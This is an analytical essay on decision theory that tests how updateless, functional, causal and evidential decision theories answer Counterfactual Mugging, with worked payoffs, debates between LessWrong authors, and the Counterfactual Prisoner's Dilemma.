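Wei Dai's first rule, from 2009, does not need a special arrow, because the agent never removes heads from the calculation. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a precise version. The agent receives an input *X* and has to return an output *Y*. *E* is a complete history of what happens in every world program the agent cares about, and *U*(*E*) is its utility. A function *M*, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that *E* would be the history if the agent returned *Y* on input *X*. For the input it has received, the agent chooses the output that maximises

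EU_X(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), summed over all histories *E*.

When Omega asks for the money, an updateless agent still gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, the figure Nesov gives, and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays. LessWrong's page describes this rule as evidential decision theory (EDT) with the observations dropped.

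In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai uses an urn containing five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards it for giving a high probability to what happens. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so Dai's agent says 4/9, just as an agent that updates would.

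An updateless agent's answer to "the first ball was red" matters only in runs that begin with a red ball. These runs have a prior weight of one half, which halves the contribution of every possible answer, so their ranking is the same whether or not the agent updates. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent's answer to Omega's request matters on tails and, through the prediction, on heads too, so removing heads from the calculation changes the ranking.

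AlephNeil (2010) argues in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that a player who doesn't forget anything does well by updating first and then choosing, as long as outcomes depend only on chance and on what the player actually does. This method can fail when the game contains what AlephNeil calls telepathic robots, such as Omega, which respond to the player's strategy for a situation whether or not the player ever reaches it. According to AlephNeil, UDT maximises unconditional expected utility and so "submits to a Counterfactual Mugging".

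### The correction of 2010

Dai later found a mistake in his first rule. The rule chooses an output only for the input the agent receives, so the agent has to guess what it would have done with other inputs. In some problems, the agent therefore fails to coordinate with itself.

LessWrong's page illustrates the mistake with a small game. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. The agent should take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

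Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks that on tails it would choose $20 with probability *r*. Choosing $20 is then worth $20*r*, and choosing $10 is worth $10(1 − *r*). If *r* is less than 1/3, an agent following the first rule chooses $10. With *r* = 0.2, the expected values are $4 for choosing $20 and $8 for choosing $10. If the agent sees tails and thinks it would be equally unlikely to choose $20 on heads, it also chooses $10. The two choices match, so the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. Its choices bear out its low estimate of *r*, and the rule gives it no way to raise that estimate.

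Dai's 2010 correction, UDT1.1, removes the guess by choosing for all inputs at once. An input-output mapping *f* assigns an output to every input the agent might receive, so it is a policy. McAllister gives the expected utility of a mapping as

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), summed over all histories *E*.

*M*(*f*, *E*) is now the probability that *E* would be the history if the agent implemented the whole mapping *f*. The agent finds the best mapping, *f*\*, before it looks at its input, and on receiving *X* it returns *f*\*(*X*). The coin game has four mappings. Choosing $20 on both sides is worth $20, choosing $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing. An agent that follows the corrected rule therefore always chooses $20.

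Discussing Dai's own example, one defender of the first rule argued that the rule needed no correction, because a designer could give the agent a mathematical intuition that led it to act correctly. A critic called this cheating, since the designer would have chosen the good strategies first and then attributed them to the agent's intuition. The same complaint could be made against the hand-drawn TDT graph, because there too the person setting up the problem has already worked out what the decision rule was supposed to work out.

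In Nesov's problem the two UDT rules agree because the agent has to decide on only one input, the request. It can pay or refuse, so there are two mappings to compare, with values of $4,950 and $0. But choosing a mapping requires more foresight than choosing an output. McAllister has to supply a set of possible mappings in advance, and Demski and Garrabrant note that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

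The sum of $4,950 also assumes that the prior contains nothing except Omega and its coin. LessWrong readers have imagined an "anti-mugger", sometimes called Nomega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone who would pay. Suppose the agent's prior gives Nomega a probability of 0.5, and gives 0.25 each to Omega with heads and Omega with tails. The two policies then have these values:

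pay: 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475

refuse: 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

An agent that follows UDT with this prior refuses to pay, even after meeting Omega. If Nomega has probability *n* and Omega has probability 1 − *n*, paying is better only when *n* is below about 0.33. According to one reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, an agent with a realistic, broad prior would pay because the mugger is more likely to exist than the anti-mugger.

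A common objection to Nomega is that similar inventions could overturn the verdict on any thought experiment. We could equally invent a being that rewards people for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, or one that rewards them for cooperating. This is a good reason to leave such beings out when comparing decision theories on a stated problem. We should then say that UDT pays provided that the prior contains only the stated problem, or at least that the other possibilities in it roughly cancel out.

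### FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares never mention Counterfactual Mugging in their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, so we have to derive FDT's verdict from their formula. The agent maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is its observation, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including dependence on the outputs of computations. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of the agent's decision procedure on these inputs. In this formula, the observation only determines which output the agent is choosing, whereas in CDT's formula it is a condition that changes the probabilities.

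When Omega asks for money, the agent compares "pay" and "refuse" as possible outputs of FDT(*P*, *G*, asked). Changing this output changes what Omega predicts, while each side of the coin keeps its prior probability of 0.5. The expected value is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

FDT's verdict depends on where the agent puts Omega's announcement in the formula. The derivation above assumes that it enters as *x*. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an agent's world-model might be a probability distribution already updated on her observations so far. If the agent has already updated *P* on tails, heads has a probability of 0, so the formula gives −$100 for paying and FDT refuses.

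Their treatment of the transparent Newcomb problem shows which reading they intend, although the notation is confusing. The agent, whom they call Fiona, sees that box B is full. The expression she is to maximise includes the condition OBS = full, but the calculation that follows also counts cases in which B is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and Fiona takes both boxes when B is empty, one-boxing on seeing a full box has an expected value of $990,010, and two-boxing has one of $11,000. If they had kept the condition, B would have been full whichever she chose, and she would have got $1,001,000 by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing. They recommend one-boxing, which follows only if the agent does not update on what she sees.

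Their mechanical blackmail case is closer to Nesov's, because an FDT agent may have to accept a real loss. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting this about an agent who would refuse. Always paying loses $1,000, while always refusing loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. FDT recommends refusing even when the agent has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. The agent then loses $1,000,000 to follow a policy that is $100 better on average. An agent willing to do this has no obvious reason to refuse to pay Omega just because the coin came up tails.

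Unlike CDT, FDT does not update, and it treats the agent as controlling the output of a computation. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences by defining FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causality, so that changing the rule also changes it for anyone running the same code. They attribute one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem to not updating. An updateless version of CDT would also one-box, because the predictor responds to the agent's decision rule on either notion of causality. The logical notion matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code, because under it one agent's choice determines the other's. Soares and Fallenstein similarly say that an updateless variant of CDT finds the best action in a problem they call counterfactual blackmail.

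In Counterfactual Mugging, refusing to update is necessary for paying but not always sufficient. A CDT agent that Omega has scanned, but that hasn't yet learned how the coin landed, still gives heads a probability of 0.5. It refuses to pay because it treats the prediction as fixed and so calculates that paying costs $50 on average. A TDT agent lets the prediction vary with its decision but updates on tails, so it calculates that paying costs $100. Only an agent that keeps heads at 0.5 and lets the prediction vary calculates that paying gains $4,950 on average.

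### Does the agent know that the coin came up tails?

All the refusals above depend on the assumption that an agent can be certain the coin came up tails when Omega says it did. An August 2025 LessWrong post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, disputes this for cases where Omega predicts by simulating the agent. If the coin came up heads, Omega would run a copy of the agent, and a simulated Omega would tell the copy that the coin came up tails. The agent hears the same words in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it is in.

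According to the post, Counterfactual Mugging has the same structure as waking up in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails. Someone who doesn't know which room they are in should take the box, for an expected $4,950. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask what they should do given tails, because they can't know that the coin came up tails.

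If this is right, CDT and EDT may recommend paying too. LessWrong's page also notes that its verdicts for the two theories assume the agent gives no probability to being inside Omega's simulation. Let *s* be the probability that the agent is the simulated copy, and suppose it cares about the money the real agent would receive. Then *s* replaces the prior probability of heads in Nesov's sum, so paying is better when *s* exceeds 1/101. With *s* = 0.5, paying is again worth $4,950, even though the agent has updated on everything it heard.

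The simulation argument cannot explain why FDT pays in general. A commenter under the post considers a version of another prediction problem in which the predictor carefully analyzes the agent's brain instead of simulating it. The agent then has no particular reason to think it might be a copy, but as far as the commenter can see, FDT's recommendation stays the same. Another commenter says that FDT doesn't require agents to wonder whether they are in a simulation. The simulation argument therefore gives CDT and EDT agents a reason to pay some versions of Omega, while UDT and FDT recommend paying any Omega that predicts accurately enough.

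The table gives the verdicts for an agent that is certain it is not a simulation and whose prior contains only Nesov's problem:

| Theory | Standpoint when choosing | Paying compared with refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | After updating on tails | −$100 | Refuse |
| EDT | After updating on tails | −$100 | Refuse |
| TDT, if it updates first | After updating on tails | −$100 | Refuse |
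| TDT with the heads world added by hand | After tails, with heads given weight *w* | −$100 + $10,000*w* | Pay if *w* exceeds 0.01 |
| UDT, first rule | Prior, choosing one output | +$4,950 | Pay |
| UDT1.1 | Prior, choosing a whole policy | +$4,950 | Pay |
| FDT, with tails as the input *x* | Prior, choosing the output for that input | +$4,950 | Pay |
| FDT, with tails already in *P* | After updating on tails | −$100 | Refuse |

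## Testing the common reasons for paying and for refusing

Before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, and after tails it is worth $100 less. Both figures are correct, and the dispute is about which should guide an agent that knows the coin came up tails and made no prior commitment. Chris Leong raised this question on LessWrong in 2019. He leaned towards paying but thought it was harder to justify than people supposed. He argued that it doesn't help to repeat that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, because the refuser agrees but denies that this matters now.

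In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny (2023) asks why someone who wasn't born a perfectly coherent UDT agent might act like one. He considers four motives: an earlier commitment, concern for counterfactual worlds, the suspicion of being inside Omega's simulation, and dissatisfaction with every rival theory. He also asks which of these would motivate an agent "born into" the problem, with no earlier chance to commit. Nesov's agent is in that position, so the same test applies to the informal arguments for paying.

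### "You would have committed to pay"

If the agent had heard of the deal before the toss, it would gladly have bound itself to pay. All it has learned since is that the coin came up tails. It would have allowed for that possibility when it judged the deal a good one, so it has not discovered a mistake in that judgement. It seems odd that a rational agent's decision to pay should depend on whether it had the chance to sign a contract before the toss.

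Leong answers that the agent did not commit, so anyone who wants it to act as though it had must explain why. He contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where an agent that takes one box, as though it had committed to it, will usually find the million. After tails in Counterfactual Mugging, the agent would rather not be committed to paying, and refusing shows that it wasn't committed. A real contract can also impose a penalty for refusing, which an imaginary contract cannot do.

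Leong then raised the stakes with a case in which Omega asks for the agent's hand and would have saved its life if the coin had landed heads. The agent might well have accepted this bargain in advance, but it will now be very tempted to keep its hand. If a hypothetical commitment obliges the agent to pay $100, it should also oblige the agent to give up the hand. People who pay the $100 but keep the hand may be paying because $100 is a small sum.

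The argument is stronger if the agent made a more general commitment. Nesov stipulates that the agent hadn't heard of this game, but it could still have resolved earlier to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* calls this "the great commitment" and invites readers to make it. Stastny calls an agent that has made this commitment "Son of X", where X is the decision theory it followed before. Such an agent has a reason to pay even if it first hears of Omega when it is asked for the money.

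The reason depends on which theory the agent started from. If Omega made its prediction before the agent changed, Son of CDT refuses and Son of EDT can still pay, for the same reasons that CDT and EDT agents choose differently once Omega has scanned them. The Forum post argues that this difference does not matter for humans because nobody has been predicting our earlier selves closely enough. But as Stastny points out, if Omega appears before the agent has made any commitment, committing afterwards does not justify paying.

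### Resolute choice and binding

Before Nesov's post, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when doing so has become harmful from that point on. Philosophers usually contrast this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its later preferences and adopts only plans it will then be willing to carry out. If a sophisticated agent knew about Omega's deal in advance, it would foresee its own refusal and look for a contract that bound it to pay, while a resolute agent would adopt the plan to pay and stick to it without one. Nesov's agent had no plan, so resolute choice does not apply to it.

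The rule in Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* (2010) is roughly to do as you would have bound yourself to do, even if you never made an actual plan. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* calls the theory the closest academic relative of FDT, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, name both as theories that agree with EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. Meacham's rule covers an agent that never bound itself, but only by treating a hypothetical binding like a real one. Leong wanted someone to justify this step.

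The Forum post suggests instead that paying may be irrational, strictly speaking, but that an agent can still owe it to its past self, much as one might keep a promise. It tests this on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. Omega, now long dead, has left two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. Taking the right-hand box sets off a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if Omega predicted that the agent would take it on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise contains a real bomb. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, but the agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

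Beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. Most people accept larger risks to save themselves less trouble. Loyalty therefore requires someone who would have committed to the left-hand box to take it and burn. The post accepts this conclusion, though it treats whether a real person could go through with it as an empirical question. Loyalty explains why someone who made the great commitment might pay Omega, but not why an agent that made no commitment would, since that agent has no past self to betray.

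### "You should be the sort of agent who pays"

Omega rewards agents for their dispositions, before they act. If agents who are disposed to pay do better on average, the argument goes, a rational agent should have that disposition, which means paying when asked.

The last step does not follow automatically. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, as when someone makes himself unable to respond to threats so that nobody will bother to threaten him. The value of a disposition also depends on when we assess it, just as the value of paying does. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* makes a related objection to MacAskill's "Global CDT", which applies causal decision theory to dispositions and rules as well as to acts. If the coin is deterministic and the agent has updated on tails, it gives no weight to heads, whether it is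 assessing one act or its whole character.

Some people set aside the question of character and ask what they would program into a machine whose source code others can inspect. Leong thought this a very good point but noted that Omega could have set up the game before anyone built the machine. A designer who wants money and works before the toss will build a machine that pays, but a designer who starts after hearing that the coin came up tails, and cares only about this game, will build one that refuses. Imagining oneself as the designer therefore supports paying only if the designer works before the toss.

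Even a designer who acts before the coin toss need not build an updateless machine. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that we can get agents to resist blackmail by changing what they care about, without changing their decision theory. His example is a vengeful CDT agent that would rather ruin its blackmailer than submit. Similarly, we could make a CDT agent dislike refusing Omega as much as losing $150. After tails, it would compare −$100 for paying with −$150 for refusing, and pay. Omega would foresee this, so the machine would earn its designer $4,950 on average, just as an updateless machine would. The designer therefore has more than one good option, and this one gives an agent that wants only money no reason to pay.

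Abram Demski, replying to Leong, offered a version without an outside designer. He argued that highly capable agents would modify themselves, if necessary, to behave as they would have committed to behave. We should therefore expect them to pay, and anyone who wants to become highly capable has reason to imitate them. But an agent that modifies itself after tails has nothing to gain from making itself pay for this toss. Demski accepts something close to this. He says that when a CDT agent makes itself updateless, that moment fixes which muggings its successor will pay for. A successor whose prior already includes tails will refuse, though only a creator who already knew the result would want to build one.

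A comment under DiGiovanni's post on updating raises a further difficulty. Suppose someone isn't yet sure about updatelessness, but resolves that if he ever accepts it, he will follow the prior he has today. Once he accepts it, he could reason that his fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution about the prior he had at fifteen, if he had known of the idea. So wanting to honour earlier commitments doesn't determine which earlier self to honour.

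### "It pays if such offers recur"

If Omega came back ten times and tossed a new coin each time, a payer would expect to gain $49,500. The payer would almost certainly end up richer than a refuser in the actual world, because a single heads more than covers nine payments and the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 1,024. An agent that has lived through or watched such a series has ordinary evidence that paying works.

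Nesov excludes this by having Omega make the offer only once. There is also a version in which repetition does not help. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, begins with a Counterfactual Mugging that Omega repeats on a single coin flip. Suppose Omega returns ten times on the usual terms, always referring to the same toss. Judged before the toss, paying every time is worth

0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $49,500,

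exactly as with ten separate tosses. But once the coin has come up tails, a payer is certain to lose $1,000. The repeated offers were persuasive because new tosses would bring some of the rewards into the actual world, and here there are no new tosses.

In the 2019 exchange, Demski argued that an agent facing repeated muggings may refuse a few before it settles on paying, because no agent is perfect from the start. We can't call these early refusals irrational, since they depend on the agent's prior, but refusing forever would clearly be a mistake. If Omega offers a hundred separate tosses and predicts each answer separately, an agent that refuses the first three and then always pays gives up only 3% of the expected gain.

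Leong replied that he was asking about an agent whom Omega mugs only once, and that Demski's view sounded very much like permission for that agent to refuse. Demski partly agreed. He said that an agent in a pure one-off case hasn't learned anything yet, so any behaviour would be reasonable. But he thought such cases tell us little, because evolution or a designer has shaped agents before they face any decision, and he saw no difference in principle between this preparation and thinking ahead. An agent can also generalise from similar problems it has thought through, so even its first mugging need not be entirely new.

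Leong accepted that agents have histories, but not that a single game must therefore count as one of a series. An agent could learn about Omega from reliable witnesses and still meet it only once. If the only clear mistake is to refuse forever, an agent that meets Omega once and refuses has not made that mistake. Demski's point about learning explains why long-lived agents tend to start paying, but it does not settle Nesov's question.

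### Which standpoint should we use to choose a theory?

Demski's main argument, which doesn't depend on repetition, is that we think about decision theory partly to work out how we want our future selves to decide, so we should compare theories by how well we now expect them to do. A CDT or EDT agent that considers future muggings in this way will prefer to become updateless.

The alternative is to ask which theory will do best by the standard the agent will apply when the time comes. Demski considers this circular. An EDT agent that judges each future act by its expected value in that future situation will conclude that it should follow EDT, because that is what EDT maximises. Any other theory could pass the same kind of test. He adds that an agent that has switched to UDT won't switch back when it meets Omega, because by then it will judge its options as UDT does.

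Demski also distinguishes dynamic inconsistency from an ordinary change of mind. Someone may plan to go to the grocery store, learn that it is closed, and stay at home. That is reasonable, because they never planned to go even if the store was closed. By contrast, a CDT agent that considers Counterfactual Mugging in advance foresees the request for $100 and still reverses its judgement about how to answer.

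Leong thought this argument was circular too. Demski argues that the heads branch should count because payers do better on average. But the average includes the heads branch, so it can only persuade people who already think the branch counts. Demski answered that we are considering the problem now, while both outcomes are still open, and that an agent that considered only tails would be facing a different problem, in which Omega simply asks for $100. Leong replied that the story requires only that heads could have happened, and that Demski was trying to prove his conclusion by definition with his claim about the purpose of decision theory.

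Each accused the other of begging the question. Leong admitted he had no argument from first principles for considering only the actual branch. He took this as the default because he thought most people start there, and he wanted to see whether any argument was strong enough to change their minds.

Demski proposes to judge a decision theory by the expected value of switching to it now. This gives people who have not yet met Omega a good reason to become payers, and Leong did not dispute that. But an agent that first thinks about decision theory after the coin lands tails would lose $100 by switching to a theory that pays for the present toss. It would do better to adopt a theory that refuses this once and pays for all future tosses. Demski's argument therefore gives the agent in Nesov's story no reason to pay, unless we judge that agent's choice from our standpoint instead of its own.

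Demski warned that many details of his argument for paying fail for agents with limited reasoning ability. This had made him pessimistic about ideas like UDT, though he still thought it right to pay.

### "You care about your counterfactual self"

An agent may want a version of itself in the heads branch to have $10,000, even though it knows that the coin came up tails. Let *w* be the value it places on a dollar in the heads branch relative to a dollar in its own. Paying the $100 is worthwhile if *w* exceeds 0.01. The threshold is the same as in the TDT graph with the heads world drawn in by hand, but *w* now measures how much the agent cares about the heads branch.

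A weight of 0.01 is very small, which may be why the argument seems so strong. The break-even weight is the price divided by the reward, so it rises quickly as the reward falls:

| Reward on heads | An agent asked for $100 pays if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 |
| $200 | 0.50 |
| $101 | about 0.99 |

With a fair coin, UDT weights the two branches equally, so *w* is 1 and the agent pays the $100 even when the reward is only $101. Someone who cares about counterfactual selves half as much as about the actual one refuses that offer, but still pays in Nesov's problem because the reward there is so large. A general appeal to caring about counterfactual selves therefore does not establish UDT's rule. It does not even settle whether to pay in Nesov's problem without a defense of a weight above 0.01.

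One possible source of the weight is that the other world really exists. Stastny notes that an agent born into the problem can have a reason to pay if it gives enough credence to a world in which it was born into the other branch. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that such a world exists, and values money there one fifth as much as money here. Then *w* is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the agent pays when the reward is $10,000 and refuses when it is $1,000. Nesov made the coin deterministic to rule out this kind of appeal to quantum branches. The reason also does not work for an orthodox CDT agent, because nothing it does here can cause a payment in another world.

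The agent might instead care about a world that it believes does not exist. Leong asked why anyone should care about something that isn't real, and added that even if some agents do, we can easily imagine one that doesn't, just as we can imagine one that likes being hit on the head with a hammer. Decision theory normally takes an agent's preferences as given. If this agent wants money only in the actual world, telling it to care about another world changes the problem.

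Demski tried to bring out the concern by appealing to reciprocity. Suppose you know that another person would risk great harm to save your life, because they trust you to do the same. You can now save them from a fatal injury by giving up your hand. Many people would see this as a fair bargain, because their own life could just as well have been at stake. Leong answered that this will not persuade an agent that is selfish about counterfactuals. Also, the person you save in Demski's example exists, unlike the one who would receive Omega's $10,000.

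Using concern for other worlds to justify updatelessness has a further difficulty. Fallenstein showed that treating all heads outcomes as equally good has the same effect in this problem as updating on tails. Conversely, an agent that updates but gives heads its full prior weight in its preferences will behave as if it had not updated. Stastny therefore calls such preferences one description of being updateless. These preferences describe the payer well, but a refuser who does not share them has no reason to adopt them.

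### "You might be wrong, so hedge"

Someone who thinks that refusing is correct might still pay as insurance against a mistake. Leong says that a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the updateless argument is right. If it is right, count paying as a gain of $4,950, and if it is wrong, count it as a loss of $100. Paying is then better when

*p* × $4,950 exceeds (1 − *p*) × $100,

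which happens when *p* is above about 0.0198. Leong's 1 in 50 is 0.02, so it only just passes.

The threshold depends on how we compare the stakes of two theories that measure value differently. Suppose we give heads and tails equal weight after the toss, without multiplying each by one half. Paying then counts as a gain of $9,900 if the updateless argument is right, and the threshold falls to 0.01. If we do multiply by one half and the reward is only $101, *p* must exceed about 0.995. Hedging supports paying in Nesov's problem for much the same reason as a small amount of caring does, namely that the reward is a hundred times the price.

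Hedging may be the most practical advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but as Leong recognised, it does not help with the theoretical question. An agent that hedges is unsure whether it should pay, and to set *p*, it must judge how good the other arguments are.

### The case for refusing

The informal arguments for refusing should be tested too. Leong begins with Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win. In defending one-boxing, Yudkowsky urged people not to become attached to any "ritual of cognition" and to take the option that leaves them richer. After tails, that option is refusing. On this reading, someone who hands over $100 because a formula recommends it is attached to a ritual.

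Under MacAskill's principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, if you are certain what each of your options would give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. Nesov's agent should therefore refuse to pay after the coin lands tails. The principle is attractive, but it also implies that you shouldn't pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once you are safely in the city. Someone who wants to pay the driver but refuse Omega needs a different principle, perhaps one based on Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases.

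Schwarz disputes the claim that updateless agents do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he imagines someone who can escape ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. Among people who face this choice, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent is blackmailed. The same objection applies to paying Omega, because the $10,000 is no longer available once the coin has landed tails.

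He admits that this does not refute the other side. He finds it insane not to pay the $1, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He thinks it makes sense to count how an agent's dispositions affect the situations it gets into, since an engineer designing the agent would count this. But the engineer's choice also depends on the environment. If someone were out to punish FDT agents, the engineer would be wise not to build one.

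*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) gives the fullest defence of updating here. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent that can commit to paying before the toss should do so, but he holds that an agent that first faces the problem after tails should refuse. He sees no inconsistency, because EDT recommends the best *available* action. Committing is available before the toss, but after tails an uncommitted agent can only pay or refuse, and the actions it could have taken earlier are irrelevant.

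DiGiovanni also considers the view that decisions should be optimal from the prior, taken as a basic principle that needs no further support. He sees no reason to decide from a perspective one no longer has. The world in which the coin came up heads had equal weight beforehand, he says, but it "simply doesn't exist". He concedes that he can't call someone wrong for accepting the principle as basic, but he objects to arguments that claim to support it with something less controversial.

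DiGiovanni mainly disputes an argument that agents who update are certain to lose money. This bears on Stastny's fourth motive, because Stastny thinks most of the motivation for UDT comes from the trouble that updating theories have with *anthropics*, or reasoning from the fact of one's own existence and position. DiGiovanni discusses a bet on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which he takes from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart.

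With one convenient choice of amounts, the bets are as follows. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected gain of $1.50. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Suppose she updates by the *self-indication assumption*, which favours worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have her evidence. Tails contains two such awakenings and heads only one, so on waking she gives tails a probability of 2/3. As an EDT agent, she also expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so she counts a win of $12 on tails. The second bet then seems to be worth

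1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = about $1.67.

She accepts both kinds of bet and ends up $2 poorer whichever way the coin lands. On heads, she wins $17 and loses $19. On tails, she loses $14 and wins $12.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will foresee the sure loss and commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then on waking she believes tails is likely enough to make the second bet a good one. He argues that the sure loss on the whole series shows this later choice to be a mistake only if one already assumes that choices should be consistent over time or optimal from the prior. He also cites a 2017 case by Vincent Conitzer in which an agent following EDT can suffer a sure loss even when it updates only by ruling out worlds that contradict its evidence.

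Some readers will still object to a way of deciding that guarantees a loss, even if no single step in it was wrong. But this objection does not apply to refusing in Nesov's problem. The refuser gives up a good gamble but never loses money, and after tails is better off than the payer. A problem that challenges someone who counts only the actual branch would have to make refusing worse in that branch, however the coin landed. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is meant to do this, and Leong came to regard it as a satisfactory justification for updateless reasoning.

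## The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma as an argument for judging policies

A few days after Leong posted his question on LessWrong in 2019, he and another member, Cousin_it, independently thought of the same variant of Nesov's problem. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin out of the agent's sight, tells the agent how it landed (heads, in Leong's story), and asks for $100 whatever the result. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted, before the agent decided, that the agent would have paid on hearing the opposite result.

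The agent now has a decision to make on either side of the coin, which gives it four policies:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying only on tails gives the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's problem. The new game is in effect two Counterfactual Muggings on a single coin, one where the request for money comes on tails and one where it comes on heads. Someone who would pay on either result gets $9,900 however the coin lands, so the advantage over refusing on both doesn't depend on an average or on the prior.

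The game is called a prisoner's dilemma because the agent who hears "heads" and the agent who hears "tails" are like two players. Each can give up $100 so that the other gets $10,000. Whatever the other does, each is $100 better off refusing, yet both do better if both pay than if both refuse. Lewis (1979) describes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in a closely similar form, where each prisoner can take a thousand dollars and gets a million if and only if the other doesn't take his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does has any causal effect on whether he gets his own million. Lewis considers this the same as Newcomb's problem except for the condition for getting the million, and he hints that even that difference may not be real.

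### Leong's inference

Leong argues that the two choices are not linked as they would be in a game against an exact copy. The counterfactual self hears a different result, so it could selfishly refuse even if the actual self pays, and nothing the actual self does can change that. The agent can secure the $9,900 only by considering what it does for both results together, so Leong concludes that we should evaluate policies instead of individual actions. He rejects making an exception just for cases that look like a prisoner's dilemma, calling it an "unprincipled fudge".

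Leong later stated the view he was attacking as *Principle F*, which says that any fact the agent knows before it decides must hold in every counterfactual it considers. In Nesov's problem, the agent knows the coin landed tails, so the principle rules out heads and the agent refuses to pay. Leong thought the new game showed the principle's flaw. An agent that hears "heads" considers only cases with heads and refuses to pay in order to keep its $100, and it would do the same on tails. It therefore gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, although a policy of paying would have given it $9,900 in both cases.

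Cousin_it added that he couldn't think of an opposite case, where an agent who cares about its counterfactual selves is certain to end up with less. No such case exists if payoffs depend only on the agent's policy and the coin, and the prior gives both sides some weight. If another policy did better on both sides, it would also have a higher average payoff, so an updateless agent would have chosen it instead. Such a case can exist if Omega punishes agents for the theory they follow, whatever they do.

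Leong's last step is to argue that judging policies leads to paying in Counterfactual Mugging. He says that once the agent has seen the coin, it is too late to work out what it should have done if the coin had landed the other way, because the decision can no longer affect the prediction. Policies should therefore be judged from before the toss. From that point of view, paying is the natural choice for anyone with a reasonable attitude to risk, because the coin is fair.

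### The objection from linked choices

A commenter on Leong's post saw no reason why the example should persuade anyone to pay in Nesov's problem. The commenter would pay in the new game to get the actual $10,000, which doesn't require the agent to care about its counterfactual self. The same decision procedure produces the agent's answer on heads and on tails, so if the agent pays now, it would very probably have paid on the other side as well, and Omega will have predicted this. The commenter calls this logically causing the reward and compares it with taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

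This reasoning works even after updating. Suppose the agent has heard "heads". Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicted payment on tails if the agent pays now, and *b* the same probability if it refuses now. Then

value of paying = $10,000*a* − $100

value of refusing = $10,000*b*

so the agent should pay if *a* − *b* exceeds 0.01. An EDT agent that sees its two choices as even slightly correlated will pay, as a reader pointed out to Cousin_it almost immediately and as Demski later pointed out to Leong. In Nesov's problem, such a correlation is no use to an agent that has updated on tails.

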